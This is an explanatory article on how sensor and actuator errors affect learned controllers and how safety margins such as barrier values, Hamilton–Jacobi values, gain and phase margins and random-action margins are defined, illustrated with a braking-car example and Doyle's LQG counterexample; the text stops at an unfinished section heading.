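# Calibrated uncertainty in the safety margins of learned controllers

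## How sensor and actuator errors enter a control loop

A controller measures a system and acts on it to keep its behaviour close to a target, as a thermostat does for a room or an autopilot for an aircraft. A learned controller does this with a rule derived from training data, usually a neural network that turns observations into commands. Learned controllers now run racing drones, heavy legged robots and robot hands. Their sensor readings are somewhat wrong, and their motors or brakes do not carry out commands exactly. Engineers leave room for these errors, and a safety margin is the amount of room they leave, measured in metres, seconds or units of error. Any margin depends on an estimate of how large the errors can get. Calibration means making that estimate match the observed errors, so that an error bound stated to hold 95% of the time does hold about that often.

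### Once round the loop

In course slides from the University of Illinois, the plant is the system under control, the sensors measure it, the actuators act on it, and the controller processes the sensor signals and drives the actuators. The rule that maps sensor signals to actuator signals is the control law, which machine-learning researchers call the policy.

When a car approaches a wall, its state, x, is the set of numbers that matter for what happens next, here its distance to the wall and its speed. The controller cannot observe x directly, so its software computes an estimate, x̂, from a camera image. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write this as x̂ = x + e. The error e is unknown for any particular image, but they assume it lies within a set that may differ from image to image.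 This sensor error includes errors from both the camera and the software. The policy uses x̂ to choose a command, such as a deceleration of 8 m/s². The brakes deliver a slightly different deceleration, and the difference is the actuator error. The true state and the delivered deceleration then determine the next state, the camera takes another picture, and the loop repeats.

Almost any part of this loop can be learned. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann and Deshmukh) lists object detection, state estimation, prediction, and modelling and control. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a racing drone that won a 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi and beat three human world-champion pilots. One neural network finds the racing gates in the camera image. An estimator combines the result with a physical model of the drone to work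 out its position and motion. A second network, with three layers of 64 neurons, maps that estimate directly to motor commands 500 times a second.

The dynamics model, which predicts how a system responds to a command, can also be learned from data. In *KlaskTron* (2026), a paper on a physical platform for agents that play against each other, a small network predicts the next velocity from the last ten time steps of commands and velocities. From about 12.5 minutes of recorded motion, it learned the delay of the real motors and the point beyond which they could not accelerate. Policies trained in simulation with this model worked on the hardware immediately, whereas policies trained on an idealised motor, with randomised physical parameters to compensate, failed to transfer.

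A safety filter often sits between the policy and the actuators and checks each proposed command. Dean and colleagues define the safe set as the states where a chosen function h(x) ≥ 0. Their filter replaces a proposed command with the nearest one that satisfies a limit on how fast h may fall, which keeps the system inside the set. The function h can also be learned. The filter uses the same state estimate x̂ as the policy, so a wrong estimate corrupts both the command and the check.

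### The forms of error

Averaging several readings reduces random noise, which scatters them around the true value, but does not remove a constant bias, which shifts every reading by the same amount. The racing drone's camera sat on a flexible mount, and its angle to the body shifted after impacts and repairs. Bahnam and colleagues dealt with this by flying the track with one of their safer networks, then working out the new angle from the recorded images and the known shapes of the gates.

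Delay causes error even if the reading was accurate when the sensor took it. For a car closing on a wall at 20 m/s, a distance reading that is a tenth of a second old is 2 m too long. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) makes the same point about race cars, and adds that the worst delay determines whether the vehicle stays stable more often than the average delay does. *Onboard UAV State Estimation for Fast Flights Without External Localization Systems* (2026) reports 1,600 drone simulations that combined each of four delays in the landmark detector, up to 60 ms, with each of four noise levels. At the 100 km/h that the MonoRace drone reached, a drone travels about 1.7 m in 60 ms, which is more than the 1.5 m width of the gates it had to fly through.

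Dropout means that readings go missing or arrive unusable; the MonoRace estimator could handle corruption in half of its images. Quantisation is rounding, so a range sensor that reports in half-metre steps can be wrong by 25 cm with no other fault. Sensors also have a maximum reading, which the drone's accelerometers regularly reach in hard manoeuvres.

An actuator with a gain error delivers a fixed fraction of the command, as when worn brakes give 85% of the commanded force. Saturation means that the actuator has reached its limit. Friction prevents small commands from producing motion, and backlash, the slack between gear teeth, does the same to the first part of every reversal. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a ByteDance paper on a five-fingered robot hand, lists friction, backlash and torque–speed limits among the effects that idealised simulations omit. The hand has no torque sensors,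 so its software infers the torque at each joint from the motor current. Gear wear that changes how much torque a given current produces therefore causes both an actuator error and a sensor error, because it weakens the grip and makes the torque estimate wrong.

Lag means that a command takes effect late or gradually. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) separates its causes in measurements of a robot leg's actuator. Damping mainly affected the strength of the response to slow commands, and inertia weakened the response to fast ones. A 3 ms delay in the command path caused a phase lag that grew as the command varied faster. Hydraulic actuators are slower. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a model of these actuators into the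 simulator to train a walking policy for a robot weighing over 300 kg.

The size of an error does not reliably predict how much it will degrade control. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) used *RobustRLlib*, a benchmark that sorts disturbances by where they enter the loop, to test a robot policy that works from camera images. Blur that altered the image by 13% cut the policy's performance to about a third of normal, while a brightness change about seven times as large had almost no effect. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares noise in the observations of a simulated running robot with noise of the same standard deviation in its actions. Observation noise did more damage at both levels tested, but raising the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.15 made a bigger difference for action noise. A specification that allows "10%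 error" in everything therefore allows quite different losses of performance, depending on where the error occurs.

### Why an error at one step changes the next

The *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the online companion to a standard textbook, defines feedback as a connection between two dynamical systems in which each influences the other. A controller and its plant are connected in this way. Feedback has a large benefit, which *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2019) describes as making good systems from bad components. The drawbacks it lists are that feedback may cause instability and that it feeds measurement noise into the system.

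The car shows both the benefit and its limit. Suppose it is 25 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s. Its sensors are perfect, but its brakes, which can manage 10 m/s² when they work properly, now deliver only 85% of any command. Once a second (far too slow for a real controller, but it keeps the arithmetic short), the controller commands the constant deceleration that would stop the car at the wall. For speed v and distance d that is v²/(2d), so the first command is 8 m/s² and the brakes deliver 6.8 m/s². After one second the car is moving at 13.2 m/s with 8.4 m to go, instead of 12 m/s with 9 m to go.

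The sensors pick this up correctly, and the controller responds as it should, raising its next command to 10.4 m/s² to compensate for the weak brakes. But the brakes saturate at 8.5 m/s², and the car reaches the wall at between 5 and 6 m/s. The actuator error in the first second changed both inputs to the policy in the next second, and it left too little distance to stop, whatever the later commands.

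A sensor error enters the loop through the command computed from the faulty reading. If a car's sensor overestimates the distance ahead, the controller brakes too gently, and at the next reading the car is closer and moving faster than it should be. A bias repeats this error at every step. Noise partly cancels over successive steps, but it also makes the commands jitter, and the actuators turn that jitter into motion. With a learned policy, a sensor error may also lead the car into states that the training data barely covered.

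Errors also compound across sources. Chen and colleagues exposed their strongest method that learns by live interaction and their strongest that learns from a fixed dataset to several disturbances at once. The combination did more harm than any single disturbance, and both methods fell below half of their undisturbed score. On the locomotion task, delay alone cut the score by about two-thirds, because a late correction to a balancing gait leads to a fall. Tests that vary one error at a time will miss much of the combined effect.

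### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the system, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data or knowledge. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) gives the literal meanings of the terms as "relating to chance" and "relating to knowledge". Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare someone who does not know whether a coin will land heads or tails with someone who does not know whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. The two are in much the same position, except that the second person can look the word up in a dictionary and the first has no comparable way to find out how the coin will land.

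The moment-to-moment noise in the car's distance reading is aleatoric. Uncertainty about whether this particular car's brakes deliver 85% or 100% is epistemic, and a few test stops would remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the distinction matters less when the controller must act at once, because then only the total uncertainty counts. It matters when the controller can wait or gather more information, for example by testing the brakes early.

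The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not always firm. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an additional feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, stopping distances that vary at random from day to day look much less random once the car has a sensor for water on the road. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not aleatoric, yet does not shrink with any amount of the kind of data the system meets in use, and disappears after a single observation made in a different way. A constant bias in a range finder fits this description well, because more readings from the same range finder do not reduce it but one check with a tape measure removes it.

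Attempts to split measured uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts have not gone well. *Position* (2025), an essay on uncertainty in language-model agents, reviews results in which aleatoric estimators were about as good as epistemic ones at flagging unfamiliar inputs, which is supposedly an epistemic task. It concludes that no exact split is possible. In a control loop, it is more practical to ask which measurement, if any, would reduce an error.

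### A braking car with two errors

The same car, travelling at 20 m/s, now brakes as hard as it can. Its distance sensor reads 25 m, and its brakes can decelerate it at 10 m/s². The stopping distance is v²/(2a), or 400/20 = 20 m, so the car appears to have 5 m to spare. The actual margin is smaller if the sensor over-reads by 2 m, the brakes deliver only 85% of the commanded deceleration, or both.

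| Case | True distance | Stopping distance | Left over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No error | 25 m | 20 m | 5 m |
| Sensor over-reads by 2 m | 23 m | 20 m | 3 m |
| Brakes deliver 85% | 25 m | 23.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Both errors | 23 m | 23.5 m | about −0.5 m |

Either error alone leaves the car safe, so an engineer who tested the sensor and the brakes separately could pass both. Together, the two errors reduce the 5 m safety margin by 5.5 m, and the car hits the wall at about 3 m/s.

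The two losses add up because the distance reading does not affect how long the car takes to stop. Other pairs of errors interact. If the car is travelling at 21 m/s when its speedometer shows 20, it needs 2.05 m more to stop with sound brakes and 2.4 m more with the weak ones, so adding separate allowances for speed and brakes would give too small a total.

The figures of 2 m and 85% are assumed. Real designers have perhaps a manufacturer's tolerance and a log of test drives in which the sensor over-read by 40 cm on one day and 1.1 m on another. They can describe the error as a range that it never leaves, or as a distribution with a spread and a tail. This choice determines what kind of safety margin they can calculate.

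A computed safety margin can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct, because the inputs can be wrong. The car's computer may show 5 m to spare when the car is actually half a metre short, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error. The MonoRace team's simulator predicted real completion times closely but crash rates less well, because it did not accurately model the errors in vision-based state estimation that sometimes made the real drone crash. A margin computed in that simulator would not have accurately accounted for those errors either.

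An error bound can cover the worst case or only most cases. If 2 m and 85% are the worst values that can ever occur, a car that brakes hard once the reading falls to 26 m will never hit the wall, but it will brake earlier than it needs to on nearly every approach. Suppose instead that tests show an over-read of less than 1 m on 95 occasions out of 100. The designers could allow for 1 m, let the car come a metre closer before braking, and accept that the error will sometimes exceed the allowance. Conformal prediction derives such bounds from recorded errors. Lindemann and Deshmukh recommend it, arguing that older verification methods scale badly or are overly conservative. If the remaining 5% refers to whole approaches to the wall, the error exceeds the allowance on about one approach in twenty, but if it refers to single steps of a loop that runs 500 times a second, the bound fails about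 25 times every second.

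## What a safety margin measures

The braking car appears to have 5 m left in front of the wall, which is a safety margin in the everyday sense. Papers on learned controllers use the phrase, or close variants, for at least five quantities that have different units and allow for different kinds of error.

| Margin | What it measures | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barrier value | How far the state is inside the safe set, on a scale the designer chose | The unit of that scale |
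| Hamilton–Jacobi value | Smallest future distance to failure under the safest policy | The unit of that distance |
| Gain and phase margin | Change in the loop's gain or timing that makes it unstable | Ratio or decibels; degrees |
| Observation radius | Error in a reading that leaves the chosen action the same, or safe | The unit of the reading |
| Random-action margin | Random actions tolerated before expected reward falls too far | Number of actions |

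### Barrier values

A safety filter uses a control barrier function h(x) to define the safe set, and h is zero on the set's boundary. For the braking car, with distance d, speed v and full braking deceleration a = 10 m/s², one such function is h = d − v²/(2a), which is again 5 m at a distance of 25 m and a speed of 20 m/s.

A positive h at one moment does not keep the car safe at the next. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that does. In every state, the controller must have some command available for which

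dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set h may fall quickly, near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. If α(h) is just h, with time in seconds, the car at 25 m has to brake at 7.5 m/s² or more. Earlier versions of the condition required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, which Ames and colleagues call stronger than necessary. Under that rule a car a kilometre from the wall would already have to brake as hard as it could.

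Their main theorem covers any controller whose commands always satisfy the condition and do not jump as the state changes. If the slope of h is not zero on the boundary, such a controller keeps the system in the safe set. If noise or modelling error pushes the system out anyway, the controller brings it back. This recovery requires the condition to hold outside the safe set as well. It does not hold there for the car, because past the last safe braking point, full braking can only keep h from falling further.

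The number depends on how the designer wrote h. For example, a − v²/(2d), the braking deceleration left in reserve, is positive in exactly the same states as d − v²/(2a), but for the same car at the same moment it equals 2 m/s² instead of 5 m. Values of h are therefore comparable only with other values of the same h. They also depend on an accurate state and model, so designers who expect errors tighten the condition by an allowance.

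### Hamilton–Jacobi values

A badly chosen h can be worthless. If the designer had used plain distance, h = d, a car 1 m from the wall at 20 m/s would have a margin of 1 m and no way to stop. Hamilton–Jacobi analysis starts from a plain distance to failure, ℓ(x), which is negative once the system has failed, and computes a function that takes the dynamics into account:

V(x) = the largest value, over all policies, of the smallest future ℓ, under the worst disturbance.

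*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a zero-sum game between the controller and an adversarial disturbance. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 are those from which some policy can avoid failure forever, whatever the disturbance does. If ℓ is the car's distance to the wall, V is again d − v²/(2a), or 5 m. If the disturbance can weaken the brakes to 85% of full strength, V drops to 1.5 m. Barrier functions and Hamilton–Jacobi values coincide in this example but not always. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, points to a class of equations whose solutions are provably both.

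V depends on the state and the safest possible policy, so it stays at 5 m even for a car whose actual policy never brakes. The definition also assumes that the safest policy has access to the true state, so a disturbance in the dynamics does not account for errors in measuring that state.

To learn V from data, researchers use its Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the value of the next one, x′:

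V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over commands of min over disturbances of V(x′) }.

The smallest distance from now on is either the present distance or the smallest distance from the next step on. As a training target this equation has a flaw, because it has many solutions. A constant function set below every possible ℓ satisfies it too. The usual repair, due to Fisac and colleagues, adds a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

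V(x) = (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ min{ ℓ(x), max over commands of min over disturbances of V(x′) }.

*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues, though it writes the equation for a fixed policy and with the opposite sign. The discounted equation has exactly one solution, which approaches the original V as γ approaches 1. For any γ below 1, the solution only approximates V, as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* notes for the most widely used form of the equation.

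The discounted value is never below the true one, because the formula mixes in the present distance ℓ(x), which is never smaller than the smallest future distance. The approximation can therefore classify an unsafe state as safe. The car with both errors is 23 m from the wall, and its brakes manage only 8.5 m/s². If distance past the wall counts as negative, its true value is about −0.5 m. With ten updates a second and γ = 0.99, the exact solution of the discounted equation is about +1.3 m, so a network that learned it perfectly would classify the car as safe even though it cannot stop in time. With γ = 0.999, the value is about −0.3 m, which has the correct sign.

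### Gain and phase margins

Gain and phase margins come from classical control engineering and concern stability, which means that disturbances die out instead of growing. They assume a linear loop, so for a neural network they describe at most a linear approximation around one operating point. In *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020) multiply the combined response of plant P and controller K, L = PK, by a factor f that equals 1 when the model is exact. The loop reaches the edge of instability when 1 + fL = 0 at some frequency, because a signal at that frequency then passes around the loop unchanged and sustains itself.

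The gain margin is the range of positive real factors, g_L < g < g_U, over which the loop stays stable. Brakes that deliver 85% of every command correspond to g = 0.85. Engineers often convert the factor to decibels, 20 log₁₀(g). The phase margin is the largest angle φ by which the signal can lag or lead before the loop becomes unstable. A delay of τ seconds shifts a signal of frequency ω by ωτ radians, so the phase margin also limits how much delay the loop can tolerate.

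In one of their examples, L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10). This loop tolerates any reduction in gain and any increase up to a factor of 3.6, or 11 dB. Its phase margin is 29.1° at 1.78 radians per second, so it tolerates an added delay of up to about 0.29 s. Typical requirements are 6 dB and 45°, so the loop easily meets the gain requirement but not the phase requirement.

A loop can pass both tests and still tolerate little simultaneous change in gain and phase. Seiler and colleagues construct a loop that stays stable for gain factors from 0.2 to 2.1 and has a phase margin of 45°, but becomes unstable when gain and phase both change slightly. Real plants differ from their models in both at once. They write that hand-designed controllers were usually too simple to have this problem, but that an automated search over a rich class of controllers may improve both margins while reducing tolerance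 to combined changes. Training a policy is one such search. They recommend the disk margin, which measures tolerance to simultaneous changes in gain and phase.

### The observation radius

For a policy π and a reading x̂, the observation radius is the largest r such that π chooses the same action for every reading within distance r of x̂. If the sensor error is smaller than r, the policy chooses the same action it would have chosen given the true state. Commands that vary continuously, such as a steering angle, need a looser definition, which requires every command the policy could issue for readings within the radius to be safe. A radius is certified if it has been proved, which takes considerable computation for a neural network.

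A car that brakes hard whenever its range sensor reads 26 m or less has a radius of 4 m when the reading is 30 m. For a camera, the radius is in units of pixel brightness and depends on how one measures the distance between two images. A limit on the change in any single pixel allows quite different errors from a limit on the total change.

The same-action radius measures consistency only. A policy that never brakes has an infinite radius in every state.

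### The random-action margin

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, count mistakes. They wanted a number that would tell a human supervisor when an autonomous system needs watching, in terms that the supervisor can interpret. Their starting point is true criticality, the expected loss of reward if the agent acts at random for n steps, beginning at time t, and then returns to its policy:

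c(t, n; π) = E[R | policy π throughout] − E[R | n random actions, then π].

R is the total future reward, with later rewards discounted. The margin for a tolerance ζ is the largest n for which c is at most ζ, both at that n and at every smaller one. If c exceeds ζ after a single random action, the margin is zero.

Measuring true criticality means replaying the same moment many times in a simulator, which is too slow for live use. The supervisor therefore gets a proxy criticality, a number computed immediately from the agent's network. For agents trained with the A3C algorithm, this is the gap between the log-probabilities of the most and least likely actions. For agents trained with APE-X, which learns to predict the reward that follows each action, it is the gap between the highest and lowest predictions. A large gap indicates that the choice of action matters.

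The link between the proxy and true criticality is statistical. For each combination of game and algorithm, Grushin and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes, picked one moment in each, and recorded the proxy value and the true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. They picked half of the moments at random and the other half to spread evenly over the range of proxy values, because most moments in these games have a very low proxy value. They smoothed the results into a density plot and read off the 95th percentile of true criticality for each proxy value and each number of random actions, n. The estimated margin is the largest n for which this percentile is within the tolerance, provided it is also within the tolerance for every smaller n tested. Collecting the data for all four combinations took about a week on one desktop computer, but looking up a margin afterwards is immediate.

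The games were Pong, a simple table tennis game, and Beamrider, in which the player's ship shoots at enemy ships. In Beamrider, the margins shrank before the ship was destroyed. At a tolerance of 1.0, the A3C agent's margin averaged 9.2 random actions over whole episodes and 2.5 one step before the ship's destruction. For the APE-X agent, the averages were 4.7 and 2.0. The lowest 5% of margins accounted for 47% of A3C's losses and 22% of APE-X's, both well above the 5% expected by chance. From the A3C result, Grushin and colleagues infer that supervising 5% of decisions might prevent almost half of the losses. However, these percentages are based on proxy values just before the loss, so they do not establish that an alarm would give a supervisor time to act. Pong could not be used for a comparable test because the trained agents rarely lost a point.

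To find how often the bounds failed, they fitted the percentile curves to part of the data and checked them on 200 held-out moments. True criticality should exceed the 95th percentile 5% of the time. Across the 24 combinations of game, algorithm and n, their published errors imply failure rates between 0% and 7%, and only six combinations exceeded 5%. A 7% rate means 14 failures instead of the expected 10, a difference chance could easily produce.

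That result is good on average across all proxy values, but supervisors care most about the high ones, where data are scarce. Grushin and colleagues give a very rough estimate, by their own description, that the percentile for an individual proxy value could be off by 8 to 10 points, so a stated 5% could be as much as 15%. They also discarded the 5% of samples with the highest proxy values before fitting the curves, so the most extreme readings can fall outside the lookup table.

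For the APE-X agent in Pong, 32 random actions often did less damage than 16. The random actions could leave the agent "confused", in the paper's word, so that it lost a second point after they had stopped. Because more random actions are not always worse, the definition requires every smaller n to be tolerable too.

#### What random actions leave out

Random actions are a poor model of a biased sensor because their effects partly cancel, while those of a bias add up. Suppose each wrong command moves a drone 10 cm sideways. After 16 random pushes to the left or right, it is typically about 40 cm off course, but after 16 pushes to the left it is 160 cm off. A bias also continues beyond n steps, whereas under the definition an undisturbed policy then regains control.

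Adversarial errors differ even more from random ones. True criticality is an average over action sequences. With six possible actions there are about 1.7 million sequences of eight, so a single fatal one barely changes the average, but an attacker who can steer the agent's readings would aim for that sequence. The 95% confidence does not cover this risk, because it refers to variation between moments of play, not between action sequences. In *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, the earlier, two-page version of the work, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023) explain that they did not use the worst action instead because it could only be identified using the policy, which may not account for its own failings. They leave the effect of adversarial attacks on the margins to future work.

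A faulty sensor corrupts the proxy, just as it corrupts a safety filter's check, so the supervisor would look up the margin for a situation the agent is not in.

### One margin says little about another

The five quantities can contradict one another. If a car is too close to a wall to avoid hitting it, its Hamilton–Jacobi value is negative. But if its reward depends only on whether it crashes, its true random-action margin is unlimited, because random commands do no worse than the policy's. Grushin and colleagues found a milder case in Beamrider. When the agent's own bad choices destroy its ship, true criticality is low because random actions would hardly have done worse. Their estimated margins still fell before these losses, giving a warning, because the proxy for true criticality tended to be high even though true criticality was low.

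A controller can crash even when its safety margins are computed correctly. The car whose policy never brakes has a Hamilton–Jacobi value of 5 m and an infinite observation radius, and it crashes. A control loop with large gain and phase margins will eventually settle at its target, but it may overshoot first and hit a wall just beyond the target.

A controller can be optimal and have an exact description of the noise it will meet, yet have no guaranteed tolerance for anything else. The control theorist John Doyle showed this with a counterexample published in 1978.

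### Doyle's example

The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem is about as favourable as a control problem with noisy sensors can be. The system is linear, the noise is Gaussian with known variances, and the cost is the sum of squared deviations of the state and squared commands. In the optimal controller, a Kalman filter estimates the state from the sensor readings, and a fixed set of gains turns the estimate into a command.

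Doyle's system has two state variables, one command u and one reading y:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + noise, y = Cx + sensor noise,

with A = [1 1; 0 1], B = [0; 1] and C = [1 0], where semicolons separate rows. Only the first state variable is visible to the sensor, and without control both grow exponentially. The noise in the dynamics has variance W and affects both state variables equally, and the sensor noise has variance 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal command is −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), and the filter corrects each estimated variable by k times the difference between the actual and the predicted reading, where

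f = 2 + √(4 + q) and k = 2 + √(4 + W).

If the actuator delivers m times each command, the loop's stability depends on the roots of a fourth-degree polynomial whose constant term is 1 + (1 − m)fk. The loop is unstable if that term is negative, so m must stay below 1 + 1/(fk). For q = W = 1,000, the gains f and k are both about 33.7 and their product is about 1,135, so an actuator that delivers 0.09% too much destabilises the loop. Raising q or W raises the gains and pushes the tolerance towards zero, so no positive gain margin holds for all LQG controllers.

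The filter predicts the next state as if the actuator had delivered exactly u. With gains this high, the commands and corrections are large, and a tiny difference between u and what the actuator delivers keeps growing.

Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, converted the example to a controller that acts every 0.1 s. The matrices become A = [1.1052 0.1105; 0 1.1052] and B = [0.0053; 0.1052], while C, q and the noise variances stay the same. The optimal controller stays stable only while the gain factor is between 0.9802 and 1.0007, and its phase margin is 0.070°. Brakes that deliver 85% of each command would give a gain factor of 0.85, far outside that range. The example describes the noise exactly, so an error bound derived from that description would have perfect coverage while the actuator behaves as modelled, but an exact description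 of the noise doesn't protect against other kinds of error.

Controllers that can observe the whole state do better in continuous time, where the optimal gains have provably good margins. This guarantee does not hold for digital control. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis et al., 2026) shows that in a fully observed discrete-time system related to Doyle's, the tolerated increase in gain can also become arbitrarily small.

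### The same fragility in a learned controller

LQG is a special case of reinforcement learning in which the agent sees only part of the state, and Venkataraman and Seiler used it to test whether a learned policy has the same weakness. Their policy had four adjustable parameters and no built-in knowledge of the matrices. They started from 30,000 random settings, improved each with 100 gradient steps and kept the best. (To save time they computed each policy's expected reward and its gradient exactly, where an ordinary implementation would estimate them from simulations.)

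| Controller | Cost | Gain factors tolerated | Phase margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal LQG | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.070° |
| Learned policy | 148,800 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | 0.331° |

The learned policy came within about 8% of the optimal cost but shared the optimal controller's fragility. A 1.1% increase in gain would destabilise it, so a policy trained in simulation could fail on the real machine, and one trained on a particular robot could fail on another of the same model.

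Adding more noise during training does not fix this. On Doyle's example the margins shrink as the noise in the dynamics increases, because that noise enters the loop from outside, whereas a gain error changes the loop itself. Venkataraman and Seiler therefore perturbed the input during training, multiplying the command by 1 + δ, with δ drawn at random between −b and b. They repeated the training 20 times at each of five levels of b, from 0 to 0.4. As b increased, the disk margin rose but performance got worse, so a designer can use b to trade performance for tolerance. They do not prove that a given b guarantees a given margin.

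A second example is a simplified model of a flexible aircraft. Its disk margin is given as a number m_d, meaning that the loop stays stable for all combined gain and phase changes inside a disk that spans gain factors from 1/m_d to m_d. The optimal controller has m_d = 1.0091, so it tolerates a gain change of less than 1% in either direction. In 25 training runs without perturbation, the costs were all between 0.0075 and 0.0085, against an optimum of 0.0072, but m_d varied from 1.0131 to 1.31. Some runs thus produced a policy that tolerates a 30% increase in gain and others a policy that tolerates hardly any, and reward alone would not have distinguished them.

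### How much data a fragile system demands

A designer might hope to avoid the problem by collecting more data and modelling the actuator more precisely. Lee and colleagues prove a limit on how quickly that can work. A learner receives N recorded runs of an unknown linear system and returns a linear controller that stabilises it. The excess cost is the amount by which this controller does worse than the optimal one. For any learning algorithm, they show that the expected excess cost, in the worst case over systems close to the true one, is at least

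Tr(H F⁻¹) / (4N).

H measures how sharply the cost rises when the controller is designed using slightly wrong parameters. F, the Fisher information, measures how much information one recorded run provides about those parameters. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single unknown parameter, the bound is H/(4FN). The bound holds once N is large enough. It is close to the best possible, because estimating the parameters and then designing the controller as if the estimates were exact achieves twice this value in the limit.

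The paper's version of Doyle's example has A = [2 1; 0 2], B = [0; θ] and C = [1 0]. The actuator's strength θ is unknown, with a true value of 1, and a single number σ sets both the variance of the sensor noise and the penalty on commands. As σ shrinks, the sensitivity H grows as 2048/σ^1.5. F approaches a constant when a fixed controller collects the data, and the optimal cost also approaches a constant. Making σ a hundred times smaller therefore multiplies the data required for a given excess cost by about a thousand. A better sensor makes learning harder because the optimal controller then uses more aggressive commands. When the controller observes the whole state, H grows only as 9/√σ, so the same change in σ raises it tenfold.

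Lee and colleagues call the example contrived and say it has no immediate physical application. The theorem covers linear controllers of linear systems, not neural networks, and it bounds cost, not stability margins. But they find similar behaviour in a variant that is stable without any control, and in systems whose first response to a command goes in the wrong direction.

The bound assumes that the learner's model can represent the true system. If the model fixes one actuator coefficient at a value that is wrong by ε, the excess cost approaches a level proportional to ε²H that further data does not reduce.

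## Ways to represent an imprecise input

A designer needs a description of an error before allowing for it. The usual descriptions are a set of possible errors, a probability distribution over errors, a set of such distributions, and an ensemble. An ensemble is a group of neural networks trained for the same task, whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty.

Suppose the car's range finder is never wrong by more than 1 m in either direction, and all errors in that range are equally likely. This could describe two different sensors. One has fresh noise, so its error changes with each reading. The other has a constant offset, which was set at the factory and differs from car to car. You can't tell the sensors apart from a single reading, and the typical error (the standard deviation) is 58 cm for both.

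The two sensors need different handling. Averaging 100 readings from a standing car cuts the typical error to about 6 cm if the error is fresh noise, but does not reduce an offset. If the computer works out speed from two readings taken a tenth of a second apart, an offset cancels, while fresh noise causes a typical error of about 8 m/s.

### Sets

A designer who represents an error by a set claims that the error always lies inside it, but makes no claim about which errors in the set are more likely. For the range finder, the set is the interval from −1 m to +1 m.

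With several quantities, the shape of the set matters. A box gives each quantity its own interval. An ellipsoid, the errors e with (e − c)ᵀQ⁻¹(e − c) ≤ 1, can be tilted, so it can exclude combinations of errors that do not occur together. A zonotope is a centre plus a few fixed directions, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1:

e = c + ξ₁g₁ + … + ξₖgₖ, with |ξᵢ| ≤ 1.

Suppose readings reach the controller up to 0.1 s late while the car brakes at 8 m/s² from about 20 m/s. The distance reading is then up to 2 m too long and the speed reading up to 0.8 m/s too high, and both errors grow with the delay. A zonotope with a single direction represents these linked errors as a line segment. A box would also include a 2 m distance error with a perfect speed reading, which a delay cannot cause.

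A set requires a bound that holds for every error. The bound may come from physics or a manufacturer's tolerance, but no finite number of test readings can prove it. A single error outside the set disproves it, and such an error can sometimes be detected without knowing the true distance. For example, if two readings of the same stationary wall differ by more than 2 m, at least one of them is wrong by more than 1 m.

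### Distributions and sets of distributions

A distribution assigns a probability to every range of errors. The usual choice is a Gaussian with mean zero and a variance estimated from recorded errors. Engineers need enough recordings to establish the distribution's shape, including how often rare large errors occur. A Gaussian allows errors of any size, so no single error can refute it, but the frequencies of many errors can. If 20% of errors fall outside a range that should contain 95% of them, the distribution is wrong. Engineers often also assume that errors at different times are independent, and checking how often errors of each size occur does not test that assumption.

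An imprecise input can be represented by a set of distributions, assuming only that the true distribution is in the set. Control engineers call this an ambiguity set, and statisticians call it a credal set if it is convex. *Data-driven Safe Control of Uncertain Linear Systems Under Aleatory Uncertainty* (Modares, 2022) compares designs based on stronger and weaker assumptions about the noise. If the noise variance is known, the design tightens each safety constraint by √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations, where ε is the accepted probability of violating the constraint. For ε = 5%, that is about 4.4 standard deviations. Gaussian noise would require only 1.6, but the larger factor is enough for every distribution with the same mean and variance.

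If the variance has to be estimated from N samples, the ambiguity set contains every variance within a distance

r = (2L²/√N) × (2 + √(2 ln(2/β)))

of the estimate. L is the largest possible error, and β is the probability that the set misses the true variance. For the range finder, with L = 1 m and β = 5%, it takes about 800 readings to bring r down to the size of the variance itself. (Strictly, the formula suits the range finder better than the Gaussian noise it was written for, because a Gaussian has no largest value.) For noise of unknown shape, Modares limits the average of the worst outcomes, the conditional value-at-risk.

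Data can rule out an ambiguity set only if they are improbable under every distribution in it, so a larger set is safer but harder to test. All of these designs assume that the noise has mean zero and is independent from step to step. A constant offset violates both assumptions, however large r is.

### Ensembles and their two variances

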